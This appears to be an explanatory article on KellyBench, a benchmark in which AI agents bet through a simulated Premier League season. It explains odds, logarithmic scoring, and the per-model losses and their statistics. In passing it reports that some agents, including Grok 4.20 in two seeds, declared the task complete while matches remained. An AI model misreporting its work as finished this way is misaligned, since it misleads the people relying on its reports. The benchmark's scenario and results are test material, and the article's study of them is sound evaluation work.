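# KellyBench: how frontier AI models lost money on simulated Premier League betting

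## What KellyBench is and what was reported

KellyBench is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, that measures how well a language model manages money over a long series of bets. The model starts with simulated cash and goes through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football, one day of matches at a time. Before each day's matches it sees odds from real bookmakers and places its bets, and afterwards it receives the results. It is told to grow its money as much as possible over the season. General Reasoning, a London start-up, released the test in April 2026. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and the results.

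Every model lost money on average, though no real money was at stake. In the current version of the paper, the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, lost an average of 7.9% of its starting pot over five attempts at the season. The worst, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, lost 89.6%. Of the 25 attempts across all models, 3 ended in profit and 6 lost the entire pot.

The rules require at least one bet on each of the season's 120 matchdays, but the bet can be as small as a penny. An agent that made one penny bet per matchday could lose at most £1.20 of its starting £220, about half of one per cent, and would have finished with more money than any model did on average.

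KellyBench is named after the Kelly criterion, a rule John Kelly published in 1956 for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet.

### General Reasoning

Entrepreneurs First, a start-up investor, says the company was founded in 2025 by Ross Taylor, its chief executive, and Chengxi Taylor, its president. *General Reasoning*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, lists a third founder, Kip Parker. All three are among the KellyBench paper's six authors.

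Ross Taylor described his earlier career in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026). He was part of Papers with Code, a London start-up that Meta bought in 2019. At Meta he worked on Galactica, a language model for science that came out about two weeks before ChatGPT and had a much worse reception, and then on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Before Papers with Code, according to Entrepreneurs First, he was a machine learning engineer in sports betting and finance, which helps explain the choice of subject.

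The company builds environments for AI agents. An environment is a simulated task with rules and a score, which a laboratory can use to test a model or to train one by rewarding it when the score rises. The company's platform, OpenReward, hosted more than 350 environments at the time of the talk, including KellyBench. KellyBench uses the 2023–24 season as the test and includes three earlier seasons for training.

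General Reasoning therefore has a commercial interest in the result. Its business is infrastructure for long, open-ended jobs, which Chengxi Taylor argued in the talk that the industry neglects by focusing too much on coding and narrowly specified work. This interest has more room to influence the paper's interpretations than its numbers, because each bet is settled by the score of a real match at odds a real bookmaker offered, although the company chose the models and how to set them up. Outsiders can also run the test through OpenReward, but Grady and colleagues put the cost of taking a model of GPT-5.4's class through one season at about $2,000.

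### Odds, margins and bankrolls

Decimal odds are the total a winning bet pays back per pound staked, including the stake. A £10 bet at odds of 4.00 pays back £40 if it wins, a profit of £30, and loses the £10 otherwise.

The implied probability of a bet is one divided by its decimal odds. At odds of 4.00 it is 25%, because a bettor who repeatedly took those odds would break even by winning one bet in four.

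Take an invented match, Northbridge at home to Easthaven, with these prices:

| Result | Decimal odds | Implied probability | With the margin removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbridge win | 2.00 | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Draw | 3.30 | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| Easthaven win | 4.00 | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Total | | 105.3% | 100.0% |

Exactly one of the three results must happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%, but the implied probabilities add up to 105.3%. The extra 5.3 percentage points are the bookmaker's margin, called the overround or "vig".

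A bettor who covers every result to guarantee £100 back has to stake £50 on Northbridge, £30.30 on the draw and £25 on Easthaven. The stakes total £105.30, so the bettor loses £5.30 whatever the score, or about 5p for each pound staked. A bettor with no special knowledge should expect to lose at roughly the same rate over time, if the bookmaker's prices are right apart from the margin.

The last column of the table divides each implied probability by the 105.3% total to remove the margin. This is the simplest method, but it assumes the bookmaker applied the margin to all three prices in the same proportion, which may not be true.

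To make money, a bettor needs an edge, which is a positive expected profit per pound staked, given the true probability and the odds on offer. Suppose Easthaven's real chance of winning is 27%. A pound on them at 4.00 then pays back £1.08 on average, an edge of 8p. If their real chance is the 23.7% in the last column, it pays back 95p. The bettor therefore has to find errors in the bookmaker's probabilities that are larger than the margin.

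The invented match has the same overround as KellyBench's odds, which Grady and colleagues put at about 5.3%, with a range of 2% to 7% across bookmakers. The overround varies by match. For the season's opening fixture, Burnley against Manchester City, the simulation's odds were 8.0 for a Burnley win, 5.5 for a draw and 1.33 for a City win, which imply probabilities totalling 105.9%. These are all closing odds, the last offered before kick-off, so they may already reflect late news such as an injury to an important player.

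The bankroll is the money an agent has to bet with. Stakes come out of it, winnings go back into it, and nobody tops it up. Every agent in the 2023–24 simulation starts with £220, but Grady and colleagues rescale the amounts in their charts and tables so that the starting bankroll is £100,000. A £22 bet, a tenth of the starting bankroll, therefore appears there as £10,000.

The return is the change in the bankroll over the season, as a percentage of the starting sum. An agent that begins with £220 and ends with £165 has a return of −25%. The paper calls this ROI (return on investment), which people who know betting may misread, since bettors often use the term for profit per pound staked. The two figures can differ widely because an agent can bet the same money many times in a season. If this agent staked £1,100 in total, its £55 loss would be 5% of the amount staked.

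### Agents, harnesses and seeds

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps and can use software tools. On the opening day, for example, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic, ran a prediction script it had written earlier, read the output and bet £6 on a draw. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and a full season took 500 to 1,000 of them.

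A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a season produces more than that. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory during a long task, handles the overflow. Grady and colleagues used a type of harness called ReSum for their main results. When the model reaches its text limit, it writes a summary of the work so far and continues from the summary. KellyBench results therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and a poorly designed harness could make a capable model look worse than it is.

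A seed is one complete, independent run of a model through the season. The matches, scores and odds are identical in every seed, but a language model's output varies by chance, so each run leads to different code and bets. GPT-5.4's returns ranged from −32.9% to +34.1% across its five seeds.

### Two sets of figures

Two sets of results are in circulation, and they disagree about which model did best. Version 1, the April release, covered eight models with three seeds each:

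- Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic
- GPT-5.4, from OpenAI
- Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, both from Google
- GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai
- Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot
- Grok 4.20, from xAI
- Trinity, from the American start-up Arcee

The leading laboratories have since replaced them with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which appear in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* ranking of AI agents on legal work.

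The press coverage is based on version 1. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista, for instance, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average loss of 11% and one attempt that came close to breaking even. General Reasoning posted version 1.1 on the preprint server arXiv on 30 April 2026. It covers fewer models than version 1, with more seeds for each, and a different model does best.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
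|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 5 |
| Seeds per model | 3 | 5 |
| Best average return | Claude Opus 4.6, about −11% | GPT-5.4, −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6's average return | about −11% | −11.2% |

Grady and colleagues removed Trinity, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, saying that these models could not reliably complete the season. Trinity placed no bets in two of its three seeds because it did not find the betting tools or did not call them correctly. Grok 4.20 got stuck in loops in two seeds and declared the task complete with matches still to play, and it went bankrupt in the third. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, the paper gives only the general reason.

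The removals make sense, since a model that cannot place a bet has not really had its betting tested. In version 1, for example, Grok 4.20 came last with a loss of nearly 90%, according to *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*, an item on the share-trading platform Webull. Grok had one bankruptcy and two abandoned seasons, so that figure cannot be an average over three full seasons of betting. (Kimi K2.5's similar −89.6% in version 1.1 is a separate result.) The cutoff is a matter of degree, though, since in 8 of the 25 seeds that Grady and colleagues kept, the model also declared the task complete while the season was still running. The removals did not produce the headline result, because no model made money on average in version 1 either.

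The other change was the move from three seeds to five, which Grady and colleagues made to distinguish more firmly between the models. The extra runs seem to have been added to the old ones rather than replacing them, because El Cronista reported from version 1 that Gemini 3.1 Pro made 34% in one attempt, and version 1.1 has a Gemini 3.1 Pro seed at +33.7%.

The returns for Claude Opus 4.6 support the same conclusion. The paper gives four of the five: +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8% and −44.7%. Since the average is −11.2%, the fifth must be about −19%. Without the best and worst, the other three average −11%, which is the version 1 figure. One of those three is the near-breakeven attempt in the press report. An appendix to the paper still describes a run at −0.2% as Opus 4.6's best seed, which would have been correct when there were only three.

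If that reconstruction is right, the two added Opus seeds were 66 percentage points apart but nearly cancelled out, so the model's average barely changed. GPT-5.4 was behind Opus 4.6 over three seeds and ahead over five. Because two more runs per model reversed their order, the ranking is weak evidence of which model bets better, and Grady and colleagues' test finds no statistically significant difference between them.

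## How the simulated season works

The 2023–24 Premier League season had 380 matches (Premier League, *Man City start title defence against Kompany's Burnley*). KellyBench groups them into 120 matchdays, one for each date with at least one match, for an average of just over three matches per matchday. A round of fixtures, in which all 20 teams play, can therefore span several matchdays. For example, the opening round began with one match on Friday 11 August and continued with several more on Saturday (FBref, *Scores & Fixtures 2023-2024 Premier League*). KellyBench counts those two days as separate matchdays.

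### One matchday

The agent first calls `view_matches`, one of four betting tools. The tool returns the day's fixtures and their closing odds. The odds come from the bookmaker Bet365, or from Gamebookers or Interwetten if Bet365 has none for a match.

The agent can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, more than 2.5 total goals or fewer than 2.5. One of the two goals bets always wins, so a 2–1 result pays the "over" bet and a 1–1 result pays the "under". The goals bets also carry a margin, since the odds for the opening fixture were 1.67 for over and 2.2 for under, which imply probabilities totalling 105.3%. Grady and colleagues say that Asian handicap bets, which give one team an imaginary head start in goals, would be more realistic for a professional fund, but they chose the simpler bets because the data are public and the results are easy to interpret.

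Next the agent estimates its own probabilities. It can build or change a prediction model at any point in the season, but much of this work came early. One GPT-5.4 run made about 160 tool calls before its first bet. Once the agent has a script, it only has to run it on the new fixtures. The script estimates the chance of each result, compares it with the odds and suggests stakes. The agent is instructed to follow a rules-based strategy like this instead of intuition, to guard against betting on remembered results.

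To bet, the agent calls `place_bet` with a match, a type of bet and a stake. The stake can be any positive amount up to the whole bankroll and is deducted immediately. The agent can place several bets on the same match, and `view_bankroll` gives the current balance and the total staked so far that day. Winning bets pay the quoted odds whatever the stake. In a real market, a large enough bet can worsen the bettor's odds, but this difference matters little with a £220 bankroll.

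The last call, `next_matchday`, settles every bet against the real score, reports the new bankroll and moves the simulation to the next date. It also downloads the latest results and player statistics into the agent's workspace, where the agent can use them to update its model. After the final matchday, the simulation ends and reports the final bankroll.

On the opening day, one Claude Opus 4.6 run went through this loop in six tool calls: one to see the fixture, one to run its script, three to place bets on Burnley against Manchester City (all of which lost) and one to advance. A season of 120 matchdays took 500 to 1,000 calls, with averages ranging from 564 for Opus 4.6 to 848 for GPT-5.4. That is about five to seven calls per matchday, including those used to build the betting models, so on most matchdays the agents could have done little more than look at the fixtures, run a script, bet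 and move on.

### The workspace and the agent's memory

The agent writes and runs its code in a sandbox, a computer isolated from the outside world. It has seven coding tools:

- `bash` runs commands, including Python programs
- `read`, `write` and `edit` open, create and change files
- `glob` finds files by name, and `grep` searches their contents
- `todo_write` keeps a to-do list

Grady and colleagues copied the specifications of these tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This may slightly help Anthropic's models, since they have probably had more practice with them.

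The sandbox has 4 processors and 16GB of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop, and includes the standard Python libraries for data analysis. A command stops after 30 seconds unless the agent sets a longer limit. The sandbox has no network access, so the agent cannot look up scores or download more data. It rejects commands that match common ways of fetching web pages, and three such attempts disqualify the agent and reduce its bankroll to zero.

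Files in the sandbox last for the whole season, but the agent's working memory does not. A run produced between about 100,000 and 1.7 million distinct tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. When the history of the task, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results no longer fits in working memory, the ReSum harness discards it and restarts the agent with only the original task and a summary of the history. The harness can do this any number of times. Wu, Li and colleagues designed the method for agents that search the web (*ReSum*, 2025).

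In tests on three sets of difficult search questions, Wu and colleagues found that summarizing improved results by an average of 4.5% over agents that kept adding to their history until they ran out of room. Those agents had a limit of 32,000 tokens and made at most 60 tool calls, so the finding is weak evidence about a betting season with ten times as many calls. A search agent mainly needs to remember what it has found, but a betting agent also has to remember which script calculates its stakes, why it stopped trusting a certain type of bet and whether the season is over. The agent can recover details missing from the summary only if it saved them in a file and thinks to look there.

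Grady and colleagues ran the models with OpenReward's software library *Firehorse*, which uses the ReSum harness by default. They separately tried another harness that Firehorse supports. They set every model to its highest level of reasoning effort, so a low setting does not explain the poor results.

### What data the agents have

At the start of the season the agent has records only of earlier seasons. They become more detailed over time:

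| Type of record | Starts in |
|---|---|
| Dates, teams and final scores | 1993–94 |
| Half-time scores | 1995–96 |
| Shots, fouls, corners, cards and referees | 2000–01 |
| Bookmakers' odds before kick-off | 2002–03 |
| Player statistics | 2008 |

The match records cover the Premier League. The player records also cover the Championship (the English second division), the top divisions of Spain, Italy, Germany and France, domestic cups and European club competitions. For each match, the player records give the line-ups and each player's age, height, position and statistics, such as minutes played, shots, goals, assists and tackles.

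Some of the player records include expected goals, or xG, an estimate of how many goals a team or player would normally score from the chances they had. It can be a better guide to future results than the score, which depends more on luck. On the season's first Saturday, for example, Everton lost 1–0 at home to Fulham despite having 2.7 expected goals to Fulham's 1.5, according to FBref. A model that uses xG might therefore rate Everton more highly after the defeat than one that uses only scores.

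The agents have no tracking data, which record players' positions on the pitch and are especially useful for judging defence. They also have no separate data on set pieces such as corners and free kicks, where some teams are much stronger than others, and none on how matches develop minute by minute.

The agents also do not know who will play, because their records only include line-ups from finished matches. Closing odds, however, can reflect late team news. If a team's best striker is injured on the morning of a match, the team's odds will lengthen, and an agent that doesn't know about the injury may mistake the longer odds for good value.

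Grady and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but give two reasons why the test is still useful. First, the models made little use of the data they did have, and almost all of them ignored the player statistics. Second, an agent can include the odds in its predictions and so pick up some of the missing information indirectly. The second argument is weaker for news about line-ups, because using the odds makes the agent's forecast more accurate but the agent still cannot tell which apparent bargains are due to an injury.

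### How the simulation scores the agent

After each matchday the agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. If W₁ is the bankroll at the start of the first matchday, W₂ at the start of the second and so on, the reward for matchday *t* is:

rₜ = log Wₜ₊₁ − log Wₜ = log(Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ)

Over the 120 matchdays the rewards add up to:

(log W₂ − log W₁) + (log W₃ − log W₂) + … + (log W₁₂₁ − log W₁₂₀) = log W₁₂₁ − log W₁

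The logarithm of every bankroll between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The total is log(W₁₂₁ / W₁), which depends only on the starting bankroll, W₁, and the final one, W₁₂₁.

Suppose an agent's bankroll falls from £220 to £110 on one matchday and returns to £220 on the next. Its rewards, using natural logarithms, are −0.69 and +0.69, which add up to zero because the bankroll ends where it started. The percentage changes, −50% and +100%, would add up to +50%, even though the agent gained nothing.

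The logarithm also makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size. GPT-5.4's best seed, which gained 34.1%, has a total reward of about +0.29, whereas a loss of 34.1% would give −0.42. Because the reward is logarithmic, following the Kelly criterion gives the highest expected reward. A run that loses everything has a reward of minus infinity by this formula, so a single bankruptcy would make a model's average reward meaningless. Grady and colleagues avoid this problem in their main table by giving returns instead.

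The reward can be calculated without a person or AI model judging the agent's work. The agent receives it after every matchday instead of only at the end of the season, which is useful for training because a laboratory can see which days' decisions helped. In the published test, nobody trained the models on this reward.

### The one-bet rule

The agent must place at least one bet before `next_matchday` will work. Grady and colleagues added this rule so that agents would work on building models instead of sitting out the season. The two Trinity runs without a bet in version 1 therefore cannot have got past the opening day.

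The tool sets no minimum stake above zero, and KellyBench allows tiny bets as a way to protect the bankroll. In one seed, Kimi K2.5 bet a tenth of a penny at a time.

The paper's descriptions of two Kimi seeds seem inconsistent with the rule. It reports that one seed placed no bets for about eighteen matchdays, which should be impossible if the tool works as specified. It attributes the other seed's decline to a £25 bankroll to "forced minimum bets", but penny bets cost at most £1.20 over a season, so that agent must have staked far more than the rule required.

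### The choice of odds

The simulation uses bookmakers' odds rather than odds from a betting exchange, where bettors take each other's bets. Grady and colleagues chose bookmakers' odds because more historical data on them is public, and they plan to use exchange odds in a future version. At the 5.3% overround, a bettor with no edge loses about 5p per pound staked on average, compared with 2p at the bookmaker with the lowest overround and 6.5p at the one with the highest.

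KellyBench acknowledges that the bookmaker's margin makes the task harder but argues that it does not invalidate the results, because the models typically lost more than 10%. However, those losses are measured against the starting bankroll, while the margin applies to every pound staked. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets per season on average. An agent with no edge that made 115 bets of £4 each would stake £460 and expect to lose about £23 to the margin, which is more than 10% of its £220 starting bankroll. A loss of that size does not show that a model would also have lost at fairer odds, although the margin is a less likely explanation for losses of 50% or more.

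### One test season and its cost

The test season and the three training seasons differ in length and starting bankroll:

| Season | Purpose | Starting bankroll | Matchdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000/01 | Training | £100 | 97 |
| 2010/11 | Training | £150 | 105 |
| 2020/21 | Training | £200 | 148 |
| 2023/24 | Testing | £220 | 120 |

A second version of the 2023/24 test adds a library of research papers. The training seasons differ in their available data and playing conditions. An agent in 2000/01 would have no past odds or player statistics to learn from, because those records start later. The 2020/21 season took place under pandemic restrictions on crowds, which can weaken home advantage.

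All the published results come from the 2023/24 season. Every seed faces the same matches, so running more seeds cannot show whether a strategy would work in another season. 2023/24 was also unusually high-scoring, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, so a strategy that happened to favour high-scoring matches might have done well that season but not in others.

Grady and colleagues say they used only one season partly because of the expense. A model of GPT-5.4's class costs about $2,000 per seed, or roughly $2.40 per tool call. Five seeds cost about $10,000, so repeating them over ten seasons would cost about $100,000 for one model. The team expects systems that use several agents at once to cost much more, which would make such tests too expensive for most academic researchers.

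## What each model earned, and how much was luck

In version 1.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about a tenth of their money on average and never went bankrupt. GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 lost more than half, and each of them lost everything in at least one seed.

| Model | Average return | Best seed | Worst seed | Ruined seeds | Average bets | Version 1 average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
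| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 | −13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 | −11% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 | – |

The version 1.1 figures come from Grady and colleagues. The version 1 averages come from AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, in its summary of a Financial Times report. The summary gives no averages for the other three models in the table.

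GPT-5.4's 115 bets are fewer than the 120 that the one-bet rule requires over a full season. Either the count leaves out penny bets or some runs stopped before the last matchday, and the paper does not specify which.

### The 25 seeds

The paper describes most of the seeds individually, and simple arithmetic fills most of the gaps:

| Model | Returns of the five seeds, best to worst |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.1%, three that average about −13.6%, −32.9% |
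| Claude Opus 4.6 | +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8%, about −19%, −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −14.3%, −29.7%, about −52%, −62.1%, −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33.7%, −63.6%, −100%, −100%, −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −77.7%, about −82%, about −89%, −100%, −100% |

The approximate figures for the first three models come from their averages. Those for Kimi K2.5 come from two runs that fell to £40 and £25. With these runs included, its five returns average −89.6%, which matches the reported average.

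Only three runs made a profit, one each from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Gemini's average return of −66% is a poor guide to its typical run, because three of its five runs lost everything. Without its profitable run, the average would be −91%.

The list also helps explain why GPT-5.4 overtook Opus 4.6 between the two versions. Without its best and worst seeds, GPT-5.4 averages −13.6%, exactly its version 1 figure. If General Reasoning kept the original three runs, the two it added returned +34.1% and −32.9%. Those two average +0.6%, which raised GPT-5.4's overall average, but the two added Opus runs barely changed that model's average.

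Gemini's average return probably fell after version 1. AI Directory reports that Gemini's three runs in version 1 included the 33.7% profit and a total loss. If the third run was also one of the five in the table, the version 1 average was either −43% or −55%.

An appendix to the paper contradicts the main results in two places. It describes Gemini's +33.7% as the best single run in the benchmark, although GPT-5.4's +34.1% is higher. That sentence may be left over from version 1, where it would have been correct if the GPT-5.4 run was added later. The appendix also describes Opus 4.6 as the only model to avoid ruin in all five seeds, but the main table and the appendix's own account of GPT-5.4 both show that GPT-5.4 did too.

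### Grok 4.20's version 1 result

Press accounts of Grok 4.20's result disagree. AI Directory says that it lost everything, not nearly 90% as Webull reported.

Grok's one bankrupt run counts as −100%, so an average of −90% would require its two unfinished runs to average −85%. That is possible if General Reasoning used the money left when Grok stopped as the final bankroll. Counting unfinished runs as total losses would have made the average −100%. Grady and colleagues do not say how they averaged unfinished runs, so neither figure can be compared safely with the other models' returns.

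### How one bet changed the ranking

GPT-5.4's best seed staked 8% of its bankroll at a time. It grew its bankroll from £220 to £496, then lost ten bets in a row in March and April. Grady and colleagues say an £8.64 bet on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, at odds of 10.0, rescued it by paying back £86.40. The seed finished the season with about £295.

A stake of £8.64 is 8% of £108, so the bankroll had probably fallen to about £108 by then. The win raised it to about £186, and later bets added a further 59%. Had the bet lost, the bankroll would have fallen to about £99, and the same later growth would have taken it to only £158, a loss of 28% for the season.

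GPT-5.4's average over five seeds would then have been about −20%, well behind Opus 4.6. This estimate is rough because the agent might have bet differently after another loss, but it shows that a single bet of less than £9 could decide which model came first.

Other runs were lucky for a while and then lost their gains. One GLM-5 run reached £464 after several wins at long odds, but it kept backing underdogs and finished with £155. A Kimi K2.5 run was 70% ahead at its peak and ended with £25. Either run could have looked successful if the season had ended earlier.

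### Could the Opus 4.6 loss be chance?

The five Opus 4.6 returns differ so much that their average is uncertain. The standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, estimates how much the average would typically vary if the model repeated the five-seed test. The paper does not give it, but readers can calculate it from the returns in the table.

The five returns differ from their average of −11.2% by about +33, +11, −3, −8 and −34 percentage points. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about 24 points. Dividing that by the square root of five gives a standard error for the average of about 11 points.

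With only five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side of the average. For Opus 4.6, the interval is about −41% to +19%, so the true average could be zero or even a moderate profit.

The same is true of GPT-5.4. Its average is closer to zero, and its standard error must also be at least 11 points, whatever its three middle seeds returned.

Chance differences between runs explain the larger losses much less well. All five GLM-5 seeds lost money, and the same method gives an interval from about −92% to −11%. Kimi K2.5's standard error is less than 5 percentage points, and even its best run lost more than three-quarters of the bankroll. The method works poorly for Gemini, because three of its returns are at the lowest possible value and one is far above the rest. Still, four of its five runs lost more than 60%.

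Grady and colleagues estimated the uncertainty for Opus 4.6 in another way, with a hierarchical bootstrap. This technique creates simulated seasons by resampling the real ones:

1. Choose one of the five Opus seeds at random.
2. For each matchday of the simulated season, draw one of that seed's daily returns at random.
3. Combine the daily returns to get a final bankroll.
4. Repeat the process 50,000 times.

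About 33% of the simulated seasons were profitable, compared with one of the five real ones. The simulated share can be higher because a seed that narrowly lost money will sometimes make a profit when its good days are drawn more often. The seed that lost 0.3% would probably make a profit in about half of its simulations.

The 33% is not the probability that Opus 4.6 would make money in a different season, because the bootstrap only resamples returns from 2023–24 and includes no results from matches Opus didn't bet on. It also draws days independently, which removes the effect of an agent changing its strategy partway through the season.

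### Average returns and average rewards

The average returns in the main table are arithmetic means of five returns. The average that corresponds to the agents' logarithmic reward is the geometric mean, the constant return per season that would produce the same final bankroll if the five seasons followed one another.

For Opus 4.6, the five returns multiply a bankroll by:

1.215 × 0.997 × 0.862 × 0.813 × 0.553 ≈ 0.47

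An agent that earned these returns in five consecutive seasons would turn £220 into about £103, or about 0.47 times its starting bankroll. The fifth root of 0.47 is about 0.86, so the geometric mean return is about −14%, compared with an arithmetic mean of −11.2%. The paper doesn't include this calculation either. Opus 4.6's average logarithmic reward, ln(0.86), is about −0.15.

The arithmetic mean is the return from dividing money equally among five runs of the model. The geometric mean is the average return per run from putting the whole pot through one run after another. It is lower because a loss leaves less money to benefit from the next gain. GPT-5.4's geometric mean is between −10% and −13%, depending on its three middle seeds, which still puts it slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

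The difference matters more for models that went bankrupt. GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 each went bankrupt in at least one run, so all three have an average reward of minus infinity and a geometric mean of −100%. They tie for last place on both measures, although GLM-5 went bankrupt once and Gemini three times. The arithmetic mean can rank them, but with it one good run can partly offset several bankruptcies.

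### Which differences between models are reliable?

To compare the models, Grady and colleagues pooled the daily returns from each model's five seeds, up to 600 per model, and ran a Mann–Whitney U test on each pair of models. The test ranks both models' daily returns in a single list and checks whether one model's returns tend to rank higher.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With ten comparisons, at least one difference is more likely to look significant by chance, so Grady and colleagues raised the p-values using the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a standard method.

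| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.209 | | | |
| GLM-5 | 0.057 | 0.010 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.121 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 0.121 | 0.736 |

Five of the ten pairwise differences are significant. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each did better than Gemini and Kimi, and Opus also did better than GLM-5. The differences between the top two models and among the bottom three are not significant.

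GPT-5.4 narrowly missed significance against GLM-5, even though it beat GLM-5's average by more than Opus did. This can happen because the test uses only the order of the daily returns. The day of GPT-5.4's £86.40 payout ranks near the top, but the size of the win has no further effect. A bettor who loses a little on most days and occasionally wins a lot can therefore rank poorly and still make money over a whole season, which is the period the main table covers.

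Pooling the days also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats the daily returns as independent, but every seed faces the same matches. If a favourite loses, all the seeds that backed it lose money on the same day. If five seeds backed it, the test counts their losses as five separate observations, even though they are partly the same bad luck. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate significance.

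The alternative is to compare whole seasons, with only five results per model. For example, all five Opus 4.6 runs did better than all five Kimi K2.5 runs. If the models were equally good, complete separation in either direction would occur in 2 of 252 cases, a p-value of about 0.008. Correcting for ten comparisons raises it to about 0.08. Two sets of five can't give a stronger result than complete separation, so no pair of models could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold after the correction. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap between Opus and Kimi, at least in this season.

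### Five runs of one season

More seeds average out the luck that varies between runs, but not the luck of the matches, which all the runs share.

The 2023–24 season had 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97. An agent that often bet on draws would have tended to do badly in every seed, even if its approach would have worked in an ordinary year. Five bad results would partly reflect the same unusual season, so they would be weaker evidence against the approach than they appear.

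A hypothetical bettor shows how much luck can affect a season's result. Like the agent with no edge described earlier, this bettor places 115 separate £4 bets and expects to lose about £23, or 10.5% of the starting bankroll. At odds of 3.00, each bet either loses £4 or gains £8, so the season's total has a standard deviation of about £60, or 27% of the bankroll. The bettor would finish the season with a profit about 35% of the time.

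If five seeds placed these bets, they would all finish with the same amount, and the standard error across them would be zero. Their shared result could still be 27 points or more away from the expected result. Real seeds share only some of their bets, so they share only part of this luck.

In general, the uncertainty in a model's average over *n* runs of one season is:

variance of the average = V(season) + V(run) / *n*

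V(season) is the variance due to the season's matches, and V(run) is the variance between runs. For Opus 4.6, the second term corresponds to the standard error of 11 points. V(season) is unknown, because one season isn't enough to estimate how much results vary between seasons.

If the season's matches contribute a standard deviation of 20 points, the total uncertainty is about 23 points with five runs and would still be about 20 with fifty. Running other seasons would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding runs of this one.

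GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost, on average, about as much as the invented bettor should expect to lose, so we cannot tell from their returns alone whether they had a small edge, no edge or forecasts somewhat worse than the market's. Grady and colleagues also compared how accurate the models' forecasts and the bookmakers' odds were, which is more direct evidence of skill than the final bankrolls.

### Results since version 1.1

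Results from June 2026 add four newer models, all of which also lost money:

| Model | Average return |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | about −30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −60% |
| First Mistral model | −78% |
| Second Mistral model | −99% |

GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 did better than the earlier versions in the paper, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The improvement is more convincing for Kimi, because K2.6's average is better than the best of the five K2.5 runs. GLM 5.2's average is about the same as GLM-5's second-best run, so luck could explain more of the difference. The two Mistral results have no earlier figures to compare with, because neither version of the paper included a Mistral model.

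OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released new closed models since the paper, but no KellyBench results for them appear to have been published. GPT-5.4's −7.9% is therefore still the best published average, and it is unknown whether the newest models would make money on the test.

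## Edge: what it takes to beat the bookmaker's odds

A bettor's edge is the true probability of winning multiplied by the decimal odds, minus one. It depends on the odds as much as on the probability, so someone who picks mostly winners can still lose money. Suppose a bettor backs only strong favourites at 1.33, the odds on Manchester City in the season's opening fixture, and 70% of them win. Each pound staked returns 93p on average, a loss of 7p. Easthaven at 4.00 was a better bet, even with only a 27% chance of winning, because each pound staked would return £1.08 on average.

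The KellyBench run with the highest share of winning bets, 62.3%, was the Kimi K2.5 run that ended with £25 of its £220. With equal stakes, that win rate is profitable only if the winning bets have average odds above about 1.61. (Failed tool calls also contributed to this run's collapse.)

### How forecasts turn into growth

Grady and colleagues give a formula that relates the quality of a forecast to the growth of a bankroll. The formula assumes that the bookmaker charges no margin and that the bettor divides the whole bankroll among the possible results of a match, in proportion to the probability the bettor gives each one.

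Let p\*(x) be the true probability of result x, q(x) the market's probability and p(x) the bettor's. The odds on x are then 1/q(x), so if x happens the bankroll is multiplied by p(x)/q(x). The expected growth per match, in logarithms, is:

g = Σ p\*(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) = D(p\*‖q) − D(p\*‖p)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. For the market it is Σ p\*(x) ln(p\*(x)/q(x)), which is zero if the market is exactly right and positive otherwise. The bankroll therefore grows if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

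Here are some possible figures for the invented match between Northbridge and Easthaven:

| | Northbridge win | Draw | Easthaven win | Divergence from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 45% | 28% | 27% | 0 |
| Market, margin removed | 47.5% | 28.8% | 23.7% | 0.0030 |
| Bettor | 50% | 27% | 23% | 0.0061 |

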